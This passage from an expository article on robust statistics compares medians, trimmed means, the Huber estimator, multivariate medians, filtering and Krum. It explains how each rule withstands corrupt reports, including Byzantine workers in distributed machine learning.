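This attack uses no extreme reports, so a test for outliers or a lopsided distribution would detect very little. The median handles it as well as it handles the crude attack with enormous numbers, and more elaborate rules can outperform the median only against the crude attack.

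Huber's theorem concerns only bias. In a small panel with few corrupt members, random error matters more, so a rule with slightly more bias but less variance can be more accurate overall.

### What corruption costs under any rule

The comparison with a smaller honest panel in the previous section is one part of a formula that Peng and Neykov give for the smallest achievable error. Their attackers know the truth and all the honest reports before choosing which ones to replace. If each of N advisors reports one normally distributed number and k of them are corrupt, the worst-case average squared error of the best rule is, up to constant factors, the larger of

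σ²/(N − 2k) and σ²e² log(e₀/(1 − 2e))

where e = k/N is the corrupt share and e₀ = 2.718… is the base of the natural logarithm.

A decoy attack explains the term with N − 2k. The attackers leave N − 2k honest reports unchanged, use them to work out how plausible each answer is, and draw a rival answer at random according to that plausibility. Of the other 2k reports, they leave k unchanged and replace k with the reports that honest advisors would have given if the rival answer were true. The decision-maker can't tell which group of k supports the truth and which supports the rival, so only the N − 2k reports remain useful for choosing between the two. Any output is on average as far from the truth as from the rival, so its squared error is at least half the lowest error that any rule could achieve with N − 2k honest reports.

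The logarithm in the other term grows slowly, from about 3.3 at a corrupt share of 45% to 4.9 at 49% and 7.2 at 49.9%. When attackers replace the lowest reports, the median's squared bias is about four to six times the logarithmic term at every share from 1% to 49.9%. In large panels where each advisor reports a single number, no other rule can therefore improve on the median by more than a constant factor, even close to the breakdown point.

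This slow growth depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution. At a corrupt share of 49.9%, attackers who replace the lowest reports can push the median to about the 99.9th percentile of honest opinion. That percentile is only 3.1 standard deviations from the truth if honest reports are normally distributed, but it can be much further away if a few honest advisors hold extreme views.

### How much to trim

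The corrupt advisors may all report on the same side, so the number trimmed from each end has to cover all of them. A decision-maker who expects up to 10% corruption must trim 10% from each end, not 5%. Trimming one report too few can ruin the estimate, as in the example, where it jumps from 54.8 to 189. Trimming too many does far less harm. With the same three false reports, k = 4 gives 54.3 and k = 5, the median, gives 54, so the extra trimming slightly reduces the shift. If everyone is honest, raising the trim from 20% to 40% at each end lowers the efficiency from 87% to 72%. This difference in harm is a reason to trim for the largest plausible number of corrupt advisors rather than the most likely number.

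The statistical literature on trimming mostly deals with accidental errors, and its advice on how much to trim is divided. In *A Measure Of Relative Efficiency For Location Of A Single Sample*, Sawilowsky (2002) reports that some statisticians recommend trimming 20–25% from each end and others 5–10%. Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the data. In simulations that Sawilowsky cites, the trimmed mean for samples of ten had the smallest variance when about 16% was trimmed from each end for normal data with some contamination, but 40% for the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that its mean does not exist. For the contaminated normal data, the best trim fell to about 9% in samples of 20.

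Sawilowsky compared light and heavy trimming on seven large sets of test scores and psychological measurements, drawing 1,000 samples of each size and measuring the width of the resulting confidence intervals. Light trimming usually gave narrower intervals. For samples of 20 from a smooth, symmetric set of achievement scores, trimming 5% from each end gave a typical interval about 9% wider than a reference rule's, while trimming 25% from each end gave one 21% wider. On one very lopsided set, the heavier trim gave narrower intervals.

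*Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?* (Stigler, 1977) tested such rules on historical measurements from the physical sciences, for which the true values are now known. Light trimming was somewhat more accurate than the mean, but the mean did better than many of the newer estimators. Both studies support light trimming, but neither included deliberately false reports, so they cannot justify a 5% trim on a panel in which a tenth of the members might collude.

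### The dispute over high breakdown points

Huber warns against insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50%, and the behavior of some high-breakdown rules supports him. The shorth, for example, finds the shortest interval that contains half of the reports and averages the reports inside it. Its breakdown point is about one half, but Huber notes that its random error shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size instead of the square root. Making the panel a thousand times larger makes the shorth's error about 10 times smaller, while the median's becomes about 32 times smaller.

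The original 11 forecasts show how unstable the shorth can be. If we count six reports as half of the 11, four groups tie for the shortest, each spanning exactly 7: those from 44 to 51, 46 to 53, 47 to 54 and 49 to 56. If the advisor who said 44 says 44.1, the first group becomes the shortest and the shorth is 47.85. If only the advisor who said 56 changes, to 55.9, the shorth is 52.15. An honest change of 0.1 in one report can decide between answers more than 4 apart. Variants of the shorth later became popular for fitting lines to data, but Hampel (2005) calls estimators of this kind "pathological".

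Roy, Basu and colleagues (2026) likewise recall Huber's criticism that attempts to maximise the breakdown point often led to unstable rules. In *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators*, they take the required breakdown point as given and look for the rule with the smallest worst-case variance that meets it. Their rules fit a probability model by minimising a measure of its distance from the data. For a broad class of these measures, they prove that the best setting of the crucial tuning parameter depends on the required breakdown point and two other chosen parameters, but not on the model or the kind of contamination. This approach suits a decision-maker who can say how many corrupt advisors the rule must withstand.

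Hampel (1973) considered a breakdown point of one half usually both desirable and possible, and rules with a breakdown point near zero too risky except for very good data. When estimating a single number, a rule can have a high breakdown point without being unstable or even having low efficiency. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that a large family of rules has a breakdown point of one half.

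In the best-known member of this family, now called the Huber estimator, each report pulls the output towards itself with a force equal to its distance from the output, up to a fixed cap. The output settles where the forces balance. With no cap, it would be the mean, and with a cap close to zero, it would be the median. Five corrupt advisors among 11 cannot pull the output arbitrarily far, because the six honest ones can exert a larger total force. With a cap of 1.345 standard deviations, the efficiency on normal data is 95%. For the forecasts with three false reports of 1000, this rule gives about 55.4 if the decision-maker knows that honest forecasts have a standard deviation of 5.4. If the spread is unknown, the decision-maker must also estimate it robustly, since attackers could otherwise inflate the cap.

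This efficiency comes with a larger maximum bias. The table gives that bias, in standard deviations, for large panels under the mixture model.

| Rule | Breakdown point | Efficiency | Bias at 10% corrupt | Bias at 20% | Bias at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% trimmed mean | 10% | 94% | 0.21 | unbounded | unbounded |
| 20% trimmed mean | 20% | 87% | 0.16 | 0.42 | unbounded |
| Hodges–Lehmann | 29% | 95.5% | 0.21 | 0.55 | unbounded |
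| 40% trimmed mean | 40% | 72% | 0.14 | 0.32 | 1.09 |
| Huber estimator | 50% | 95% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 1.25 |
| Median | 50% | 64% | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.97 |

When 20% of advisors are corrupt, the Huber estimator has the same bias as the 20% trimmed mean, but it is more efficient and withstands more than twice as many corrupt advisors. In one dimension, efficiency therefore conflicts with low maximum bias rather than with a high breakdown point. Huber's criticism applies to rules that pursue a high breakdown point and neglect everything else. It gives no reason to accept a low one when a rule like this is available. Huber reports Tukey's view that all efficiencies between 90% and 100% are nearly the same to a user. By that standard, the Huber estimator loses almost no accuracy on an honest panel, while the median, at 64% efficiency, loses a noticeable amount.

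The size of the panel and the expected corruption determine whether that loss is worth accepting. Fraiman and colleagues calculated which cap gives the shortest 95% confidence intervals that remain valid under the worst contamination. For 20 advisors with 5% corrupt, the best cap is about 1.16 standard deviations, close to the usual choice. For 500 advisors with 25% corrupt, it is about 0.14, which makes the rule almost identical to the median.

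## What changes when each advisor gives a list of numbers?

Advisors often report several numbers at once. A company forecast may cover revenue, profit and headcount, and a computer helping to train a neural network may send millions of values in one message. A list of d numbers is a vector, or a point in a space with d dimensions. Unlike single numbers, points in a plane have no natural order from lowest to highest, so it is unclear which report is in the middle.

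For single numbers, the median has half of the reports on each side and the smallest total distance to all of them. With vectors, these two properties can belong to different points, and statisticians have based different rules on the two properties.

The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each entry separately. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. *The quarter median* (Baringhaus and Grübel, 2022) calls it the spatial median and describes several alternatives.

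The Tukey median, also called the halfspace median, is the point with the greatest depth, or the average of the deepest points if there are several. In two dimensions, a point's depth is the smallest number of reports that can lie on one side of a straight line through it, counting any on the line itself. In three dimensions, a plane replaces the line.

Suppose three advisors divide a budget among three projects and report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each column has two zeros, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which funds nothing. Each report adds up to 1, as does any weighted average of them, so this median lies outside the triangle the reports form, even though no advisor is corrupt. The geometric and Tukey medians are both (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This problem arises only when each list has at least three numbers, because with two the coordinate-wise median always lies within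 the area the reports enclose.

### How many corrupt advisors each median withstands

The coordinate-wise median has a breakdown point of one half. If f advisors are corrupt, every column contains f false values, and each column's median withstands them as it would if that column were the only one.

The geometric median also has a breakdown point of one half, as Davies and Gather point out. Each report pulls on the output with the same force, however far away it is. If the output were very far from the honest reports, they would all pull in nearly the same direction, and a corrupt minority could not balance them. The same reasoning limits the damage. If all the honest reports lie within a distance R of some point, and a share e of the panel is corrupt, the geometric median is at most R(1 − e)/√(1 − 2e) from that point. This bound is 1.03R with 20% corrupt, 1.34R with 40% and 3.6R with 49%.

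The Tukey median breaks down earlier. *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness* (Donoho and Gasko, 1992) puts its breakdown point at 1/(d + 1) or more, and as high as 1/3 if the honest reports are symmetric. The lower figure follows from a geometric theorem that for any set of n points, some location has a depth of at least n/(d + 1). If fewer advisors than that are corrupt, each side of every plane through the Tukey median contains at least one honest report. The output must then lie within the region that the honest reports enclose, which the coordinate-wise median cannot guarantee.

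The upper figure comes from a simple attack. Suppose h honest reports form a symmetric cloud in a plane, and m corrupt advisors all report the same distant point. That point has a depth of m, because every line through it passes through all m false reports. Through any point in the cloud, we can draw a line that passes just beside the false reports and has at most about h/2 honest reports, and no false ones, on one side. Points in the cloud therefore have a depth of at most about h/2, and the distant point wins once m reaches that number, when a third of the enlarged panel is corrupt. When each advisor reports a single number, no line can pass beside the false reports in this way, so the ordinary median does better.

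Liu, Zuo and Wang (2016), in *Finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median*, give exact counts for the version of the definition that adds false reports instead of replacing honest ones. With two entries per report and no three honest reports on a line, it takes five false reports to break a panel of ten honest advisors, a breakdown point of 5/15. With three entries, they show that two false reports can break a particular arrangement of six honest ones, which gives 2/8, or 1/(d + 1). For large panels, Liu, Luo and Zuo (2016), in *The limit of finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median*, prove the limit of one third under a weak form of symmetry, which requires only a centre where every line or plane through it has at least half of the honest distribution on each side.

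### The triangle and the price of symmetry

The Tukey median has a stronger form of equivariance than the other two, called affine equivariance. If everyone shifts, rotates, stretches or skews the axes, its output changes in the same way. This matters when the same information can take several forms, such as when one decision-maker asks for revenue and profit and another asks for revenue and costs. An affine equivariant rule gives them consistent answers, but the coordinate-wise median may not, because the median cost need not equal the median revenue minus the median profit.

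Davies and Gather use a triangle to show how this property can limit the breakdown point. A third of the advisors report (0, 1), a third (0, −1) and a third (√3, 0), which are the corners of an equilateral triangle. Rotating the triangle by 120 degrees about its centre leaves the set of reports unchanged, so an affine equivariant rule must return the only point that the rotation doesn't move, the centre at (1/√3, 0), or about (0.58, 0). If the last third are corrupt and report (1000√3, 0) instead, every horizontal distance in the triangle is multiplied by 1000. The rule must then multiply the horizontal coordinate of its output by 1000 too, which gives about (577, 0). The corrupt third can make this factor as large as they like, so no affine equivariant rule has a breakdown point above one third for this panel.

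In d dimensions, the same argument uses d + 1 equal groups at the corners of a regular simplex (a tetrahedron when d is 3), so the limit is 1/(d + 1). If each report has nine entries, corrupting a tenth of the panel is enough to defeat the aggregator.

The geometric median of the original triangle is also (0.58, 0), but it stays there when the third corner moves away, because each corner pulls on it with a force that does not depend on distance. The two fixed corners pull it to the left and the distant one pulls it to the right. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0) before and after the attack. Both rules regain a breakdown point of one half by giving up part of the symmetry.

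| Median | Changes that the output follows | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise | Shifts, and a separate change of units for each entry | 1/2 |
| Geometric | Shifts, rotations, and one change of units for all entries | 1/2 |
| Tukey | All of these, and skewing | From 1/(d + 1) to 1/3, for d of 2 or more |

Anyone using the geometric median has to choose units carefully. If headcount is in persons and revenue is in billions of dollars, differences in headcount will dominate the distances. The coordinate-wise median doesn't depend on the units, but it does depend on the direction of the axes. *Orthogonalization of multivariate location estimators* (Grübel, 1996) removes this dependence by averaging the coordinate-wise median over all rotations of the axes.

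The Tukey median is affine equivariant, so its breakdown point cannot exceed one third in the triangle example. The geometric median is not affine equivariant, because stretching the triangle does not move the median to the corresponding point. Some recent machine-learning papers are therefore wrong to give the Tukey median a breakdown point of one half and to call the geometric median affine equivariant.

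Other panels can have higher breakdown points than the triangle. Rousseeuw (2005), in another discussion of "Breakdown and Groups", considers reports in general position, meaning that no more than d of them lie on any one line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent. Several affine equivariant rules then have a breakdown point of ⌊(n − d + 1)/2⌋/n. One of them finds the smallest ellipsoid that covers about half of the reports and returns its centre. With 100 advisors and ten entries, the formula gives 45%. With three advisors and two entries, it gives one third, which matches the triangle.

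Rousseeuw proves that an affine equivariant rule can exceed this figure only if its output sometimes lies outside the region that the reports enclose, or arbitrarily close to that region's edge. Davies and Gather show that a rule they define for the purpose can reach one half for some samples, including large normally distributed ones. The very low limits therefore apply when many reports coincide or when the advisors barely outnumber the entries. In a large, well-scattered panel, the Tukey median's limit of one third comes from how the median is constructed.

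### Errors that add up across entries

The coordinate-wise and geometric medians can be inaccurate even though their breakdown point is one half. Suppose each report has 10,000 entries, and honest errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A tenth of the advisors are corrupt and report values exactly 1 above the truth in every entry. No single entry looks suspicious. The whole report does not look unusually distant either, because an honest report is also about √10,000 = 100 from the truth.

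The median shifts by 0.14 in each entry, which is the maximum bias for 10% corruption from the previous section. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, which is 0.14 × 100, or 14. The geometric median shifts by about 11. The mean shifts by only 10, so both robust rules do worse against this attack than the mean, which they are meant to replace. Identical false reports would be easy to spot, but the attackers can add some scatter and still cause an error of the same order.

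*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that the error of most natural extensions of the median can grow in proportion to e√d. The loss is also large when the decision-maker knows only that the honest reports have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) notes that the coordinate-wise median, the coordinate-wise trimmed mean and the geometric median can then err by at least the order of σ√(ed), while the unavoidable error is of order σ√e.

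This growth is a defect of the rules rather than a limit on what is possible. In Peng and Neykov's formula for normally distributed reports, the part of the error due to false values is the same for one entry as for 10,000. Only the random part grows, because its square is proportional to d/(n − 2k), where k of the n advisors are corrupt. If the decision-maker knows that at most s entries differ from zero, even that growth is smaller, because s log(e₀d/s) replaces d in the formula, where e₀ is again 2.718. For ten nonzero entries among 10,000, this replaces 10,000 with about 79.

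When honest reports are normally distributed, the Tukey median avoids the square-root growth in error, and its error is of order e in any dimension. This is because it checks the reports along every direction, including the diagonal one along which the attackers in the example moved. Checking every direction also makes it impractical for long reports. Computing it is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large input, and a related procedure that Diakonikolas and Kane describe checks a number of directions that grows exponentially with d. The Tukey median withstands fewer corrupt advisors than the other two rules but is far more accurate with 10% corruption and many entries, so ranking the rules by breakdown point alone would be misleading.

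### Filtering out a conspiracy

In 2016, two groups found fast methods whose error grows little or not at all with d, the length of each advisor's list. The error of Lai, Rao and Vempala's method grows only with the square root of the logarithm of d. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave a method whose error does not depend on d.

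Their filtering method works because a small group cannot move the mean far without also increasing the variance. To shift the mean by δ in some direction, a corrupt share e must lie about δ/e away on average in that direction, which adds at least about e(δ/e)² = δ²/e to the variance there. In the example with 10,000 entries, the variance of each entry is 0.99, almost exactly what honest reports would produce, but the variance along the diagonal is about 901 instead of 1.

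Filtering searches for such a direction and removes the reports responsible:

1. Discard any reports that are absurdly far from the rest.
2. Compute how the entries vary together, and from this find the direction in which the reports vary most. Standard linear algebra does this quickly, without checking directions one by one.
3. If the variance in that direction is close to what honest reports would produce, stop and return the mean of the remaining reports.
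4. Otherwise, give each report a score equal to its squared distance from the mean in that direction. Remove high-scoring reports, and return to step 2.

In the example, the corrupt reports lie 90 from the mean along the diagonal, while the honest ones lie about 10 from it. One version described by Diakonikolas and Kane removes reports only from the highest-scoring share e, each with a probability proportional to its score. Here that share is the corrupt reports, whose scores are all equal and maximal, so one round removes them all.

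Subtler attackers can place their reports close enough to the honest ones that some honest reports also score highly. The filter then removes some honest reports too, but each round removes, on average, at least as many corrupt reports as honest ones, so honest reports remain the majority with a probability of at least two thirds. (Repeatedly reducing the weight of suspicious reports instead of deleting them makes the guarantee certain, but is usually slower.) The filter doesn't have to catch every corrupt report, because false reports that point in different directions largely cancel out, and those that agree with each other can remain only if they add little variance. If the filter tolerates an excess variance of λ, the remaining corrupt reports can shift the mean by at most about √(eλ). With 10% corruption and λ = 0.5, this limit is about 0.22, regardless of how many numbers are in each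 list.

### What filtering assumes about honest advisors

The proofs require the honest reports to be stable. No matter which fraction e of them we remove, the mean of the rest must stay within some small δ of the truth in every direction, and their variance must stay within δ²/e of 1, its assumed normal value. The filter's error is then of order δ.

Independent, normally distributed reports almost always meet this condition when their number is of order d/e² or more. In that case, δ is of order e√log(1/e), slightly more than the Tukey median's error. If the decision-maker knows only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, roughly d/e reports are enough, but the error rises to order σ√e. For 10,000 entries and 10% corruption, the first case requires a million advisors and the second 100,000, ignoring constant factors. The decision-maker also has to know roughly how much honest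 reports vary, or the filter cannot detect an abnormal variance.

Filtering can have a high breakdown point too. Zhu and colleagues give a breakdown point of one half for a version that, in large panels, tolerates 2(1 − e)/(1 − 2e)² times the honest variance. That factor is 2.8 at 10% corruption, 30 at 40% and 110 at 45%, so larger conspiracies get through the filter as the corrupt share approaches one half. Other settings make better use of a limited number of reports, but their exact breakdown points are unknown. The basic version also needs much more computation than the coordinate-wise median (proportional to en²d³ rather than nd), although Zhu and colleagues note that faster variants remove most of this difference.

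A small panel gains less from eliminating the bias that corrupt advisors cause. With 11 honest advisors and 10,000 entries, random error alone puts the mean about √(10,000/11), or 30, from the truth. One corrupt advisor can bias the coordinate-wise median by about 13, so eliminating that bias would still leave most of the error. With a million advisors, the random error is only 0.1. If a tenth of them were corrupt, the resulting bias of 14 would account for nearly all of the error.

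Filtering also assumes that honest advisors differ only by independent errors around a common answer. Suppose a tenth of the panel honestly forecasts for a region where every figure is one standard deviation higher. Their reports affect the variance in the same way as the colluders' reports in the example, so the filter removes them too.

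## How do Krum and the coordinate-wise rules combine gradients?

In distributed machine learning, the advisors are computers and their reports are gradients. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, often millions or billions of numbers, to reduce its errors on example data. The gradient is the list of slopes that show how fast the total error rises with each parameter, so a small step in the opposite direction is a proposed improvement. In each round, a central server sends the current parameters to n computers, called workers. Each worker estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples and sends the estimate back. The server combines the estimates and updates the parameters:

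new parameters = old parameters − γ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

Here Vᵢ is the vector from worker i, F is the aggregator, and γ is the step size. Honest estimates scatter around the true gradient because the workers draw different examples.

The conference paper *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017) lists software bugs, network delays, unrepresentative local data and deliberate attacks as reasons a worker might send a wrong vector. The classical remedy in computer science is to have several machines repeat the same calculation and compare the results. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), an earlier version of the paper by Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, rejected this remedy because repeating the work defeats the purpose of distributing it. The server therefore has to judge vectors that would differ even if every worker were honest.

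### One corrupt worker controls any weighted average

At the time, servers normally averaged the vectors, sometimes with unequal weights. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no such rule withstands even one corrupt worker. Let the rule be

F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

where none of the weights λᵢ is zero. If worker n is corrupt and wants the output to be some vector U, it sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

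When the server multiplies this vector by λₙ and adds the other terms, everything cancels except U. In the first section, the advisor who reported 11t − 510 to set the mean to t used the same formula with equal weights of 1/11. Giving a suspicious worker a small weight doesn't help, because the worker can compensate by sending a longer vector. A weight of zero would help, but the server would have to know which worker to exclude.

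The server could instead choose one of the vectors it receives. An obvious candidate is the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Suppose each gradient is a single number, four honest workers report 9, 10, 11 and 13, and a corrupt worker reports 100. The report nearest the mean of 28.6 has the smallest sum, so the rule returns 13, which came from an honest worker.

Two colluders can defeat this rule. If a sixth worker is also corrupt, one colluder can report 1000 and the other 208.6. The mean of all six reports is then 208.6, so the rule selects the second colluder's report. The report of 1000 serves only to pull the mean away from the honest workers. By changing it and matching the second report to the new mean, the colluders can make the rule select any value they choose.

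Another approach is to examine every group of n − f workers and trust the group whose vectors lie closest together. A distant decoy cannot influence this choice, but the number of groups quickly becomes very large. With 40 workers and f = 10, the server would compare about 848 million groups in every round.

### Krum step by step

Krum uses distances, as the flawed rule does, but ignores the most distant vectors. Its inventors named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire around the year 800. The server decides in advance how many corrupt workers, f, it wants to withstand, and then proceeds as follows:

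1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of vectors.
2. For each vector, find its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and add up the squared distances to them. This sum is the vector's score.
3. Output the vector with the lowest score. If several vectors tie, take the one from the worker with the lowest identification number.

With the five reports above and f = 1, each score uses two neighbours.

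| Report | Nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 and 11 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 10 | 9 and 11 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 11 | 10, and either 9 or 13 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 13 | 11 and 10 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| 100 | 13 and 11 | 7,569 + 7,921 = 15,490 |

Krum returns 10, the median is 11, and the mean is 28.6. The four honest reports average 10.75. If the corrupt worker had reported a million instead of 100, Krum would still have returned 10.

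Krum does not identify the corrupt worker and may even choose that worker's vector. In this example, the corrupt worker can make Krum return any number between 9 and 11 by reporting it. A report of 10.5, for instance, has a score of 0.5, lower than any honest score. Krum still offers protection because it limits how far the chosen vector can be from the honest ones.

Krum's computing time is of order n²(d + log n), where n is the number of workers and d is the number of entries in each vector. For 40 workers, the server has to compute 780 distances. The time grows only linearly with d, which matters when a model has billions of parameters, but the coordinate-wise median needs only about nd operations.

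### Why a distant vector cannot win

The proof depends on the number of neighbours, n − f − 2. Each vector has n − 1 others around it, so f + 1 of them are not its neighbours. At most f workers are corrupt, so any honest vector V has at least one honest vector among its non-neighbours. Every neighbour of V, even a corrupt one, is at least as close to V as that honest vector. The scatter of the honest vectors therefore limits V's score, whatever the corrupt workers send.

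Now suppose a corrupt vector B wins, so its score is no higher than V's. At most f of B's neighbours are corrupt, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest. B's score includes its squared distances to those honest vectors, so B must be fairly close to them. Blanchard and colleagues compare this to the median of single numbers, which may come from a corrupt advisor but always lies between honest values.

The argument requires at least one honest neighbour, so n − 2f − 2 must be at least 1, which means Krum needs n ≥ 2f + 3 workers. With five workers, Krum can tolerate one corrupt worker but not two. If the reports are 9, 10, 11, 100 and 100 and the server sets f = 2, each score uses only one neighbour. The two colluders are at distance zero from each other, so they score zero and Krum returns 100. The median is still 11. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether n ≥ 2f + 3 is the weakest possible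 condition.

A server can run Krum without meeting this condition, because the calculation needs only one neighbour, which means n ≥ f + 3. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) warns against confusing the two requirements. The study trained models with four participants, for which Krum with f = 1 produces an output but has no proven resilience. With four participants, the median is also the same as a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end, because both average the middle two values.

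The condition must also hold in every round. In federated learning, where participants such as phones or hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data, usually only some take part in each round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that the relevant counts are those of the active participants. Suppose 20 of 100 phones are corrupt and the server picks ten at random each round. The 100 phones together meet Krum's condition, but the condition allows only three corrupt phones among ten, and about 11% of rounds will include four or more.

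### The condition on noise

Krum's guarantee has another condition, which summaries often omit: the true gradient must be long compared with the random errors of the honest workers. Blanchard and colleagues call an aggregator resilient if its average output points in roughly the same direction as the true gradient g, within an angle α smaller than 90 degrees, and if its random variation stays under control. Let σ be the standard deviation of an honest worker's error, averaged over the d entries, so that the whole error vector has a typical length of σ√d. They prove that Krum is resilient if n ≥ 2f + 3 and

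η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of the true gradient and

η(n, f)² = 2 · [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ]

The left side of the inequality limits how far Krum's average output can be from g. If this limit exceeded the length of g, the average output could point in a useless direction. The angle between the average output and g is at most α, where sin α = η√d·σ/‖g‖, so it is at most 30 degrees when g is twice as long as the condition requires.

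The table shows the formula's values for 40 workers. The last column assumes that a gradient estimate from one example typically has an error as large as the gradient. Averaging over a batch of b examples divides the error by √b, so the batch must contain more than η² examples.

| Corrupt workers out of 40 | Required ratio of gradient to typical honest error (η) | Examples needed per batch |
|---|---|---|
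| 0 | 8.9 | 80 |
| 4 | 10.9 | 118 |
| 10 | 20.3 | 413 |
| 18 | 84.9 | 7,208 |

With 40 workers, the counting condition allows at most 18 to be corrupt, but protecting against 18 takes about 17 times as much data per batch as protecting against ten. Part of this requirement comes from the proof rather than from Krum. The proof adds up the possible errors of every worker whose gradient Krum might select, although Krum selects only one, so η grows with the number of workers even when none are corrupt. Blanchard and colleagues asked whether a smaller factor would be enough.

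The condition cannot hold throughout training. As the parameters approach a good solution, the gradient shrinks towards zero, but the noise from random batches does not. The theorem therefore guarantees only that training reaches an almost flat region, where the gradient is no longer than η√d·σ. Within that region, corrupt workers can disguise their gradients as noise and bias the server's choice. Larger batches make the region smaller. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) calls the requirement the VN condition and studies a setting where it is harder to meet because workers add noise to their gradients to protect private data.

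### MultiKrum and the cost of choosing one vector

Krum outputs one worker's vector and discards the rest, so with long vectors its output is about as noisy as a single worker's estimate, whereas averaging 40 honest vectors divides the variance by 40. MultiKrum removes much of this extra noise by averaging the m vectors with the lowest scores. In the example with five reports, m = 4 gives 10.75, the average of the honest reports. Setting m = 1 gives Krum, and m = 5 gives the ordinary mean of 28.6.

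The original version of MultiKrum ran Krum, removed the gradient it selected, and repeated the process m times. Scoring the gradients once and taking the m with the lowest scores requires less computation, but Blanchard and colleagues could not prove that this version was resilient. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) contains the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, published nine years after the method was invented.

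Either rule's output can jump when its inputs barely change. Gillespie (2026), in *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus*, gives an example in which MultiKrum averages five vectors and two candidates for the last place have equal scores. If the candidates differ by 1 in some entry, a rounding error can determine which one is selected and so change that entry of the output by 0.2. This does no harm with one server, but several servers that must compute identical results can end up with different models. Gillespie therefore uses integer arithmetic, which avoids these rounding errors.

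One honest worker can also have a large influence. Suppose two honest workers and a corrupt one report −1, and two other honest workers report 1. With f = 1, Krum returns −1. If one of the honest reports changes from −1 to 1, Krum returns 1. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) proves that replacing one honest worker can move Krum's output by as much as 2C when no vector is longer than C. The output of any rule that returns one of the vectors can move no further than this. The coordinate-wise median can move just as far. This matters for privacy because hiding one participant's influence requires noise proportional to the largest change that participant can cause.

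### The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

Krum accepts or rejects whole vectors. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean, whose outputs can combine values from many workers. The formulas in this subsection follow that paper's notation, where m is the number of machines, n is the number of data points on each machine, and α is the fraction of machines that are corrupt.

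In each round, the server sends out the current parameters, and every honest machine computes the gradient over its own n data points. The server combines these gradients with the median or a trimmed mean that drops a fraction β of the values from each end. It takes a step in the resulting direction and, if the new parameters fall outside a permitted region, moves them to the nearest point inside it.

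Blanchard and colleagues' analysis of Krum assumes that honest workers draw fresh, independent examples in every round. Yin and colleagues instead let each machine keep the same data throughout, as happens when the data stays on people's phones. The errors in different rounds are then related, so they have to bound the aggregator's error for all possible parameter values at once.

The main results concern strongly convex loss functions, which are shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. After enough rounds, the distance from the best parameters is at most of these orders, leaving out logarithms and the effect of the number of parameters:

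- Coordinate-wise median: α/√n + 1/√(nm) + 1/n
- Coordinate-wise trimmed mean: β/√n + 1/√(nm), for any β that is at least α

The term α/√n is the bias from corruption. A single machine's estimate has a random error of order 1/√n, and corrupt machines can shift the result by about α times that error. This is similar to the median of single numbers, whose maximum bias is about 1.25 times the corrupt share. More data on each machine reduces this bias, but more machines do not. The term 1/√(nm) is the ordinary random error from all nm data points.

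The median has an extra term, 1/n, because skewed data separates the median from the mean, as it does for incomes. Averaging over n data points makes each machine's estimate more symmetric, so the difference shrinks as n grows, regardless of the number of machines. The table shows the three terms for a million data points with 1% of the machines corrupt, ignoring constants.

| Arrangement | Corruption, α/√n | Random error, 1/√(nm) | Skewness, 1/n |
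|---|---|---|---|
| 100 machines with 10,000 points each | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 machines with 100 points each | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The median works well for a few machines with plenty of data, since the skewness term is no larger than the random error whenever n is at least m. The trimmed mean has the better guarantee for thousands of phones that each hold little data, but the server has to know an upper limit on the corrupt share, and extreme gradients must be rarer than the median's guarantee requires. The median needs only limits on the variance and skewness.

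Yin and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better than the trimmed mean. Their lower bound uses the simple task of estimating the mean of normally distributed data when each machine is corrupt with probability α. Any method then has a substantial chance of an error of at least order

α/√n + √(d/(nm))

If β is a fixed multiple of α, the trimmed mean matches this bound in its dependence on α, n and m, apart from logarithms. Earlier methods did not match it. For example, one that first averaged the machines' gradients in groups had a bias of order √α/√n, which is ten times as large as the trimmed mean's α/√n when 1% of the machines are corrupt.

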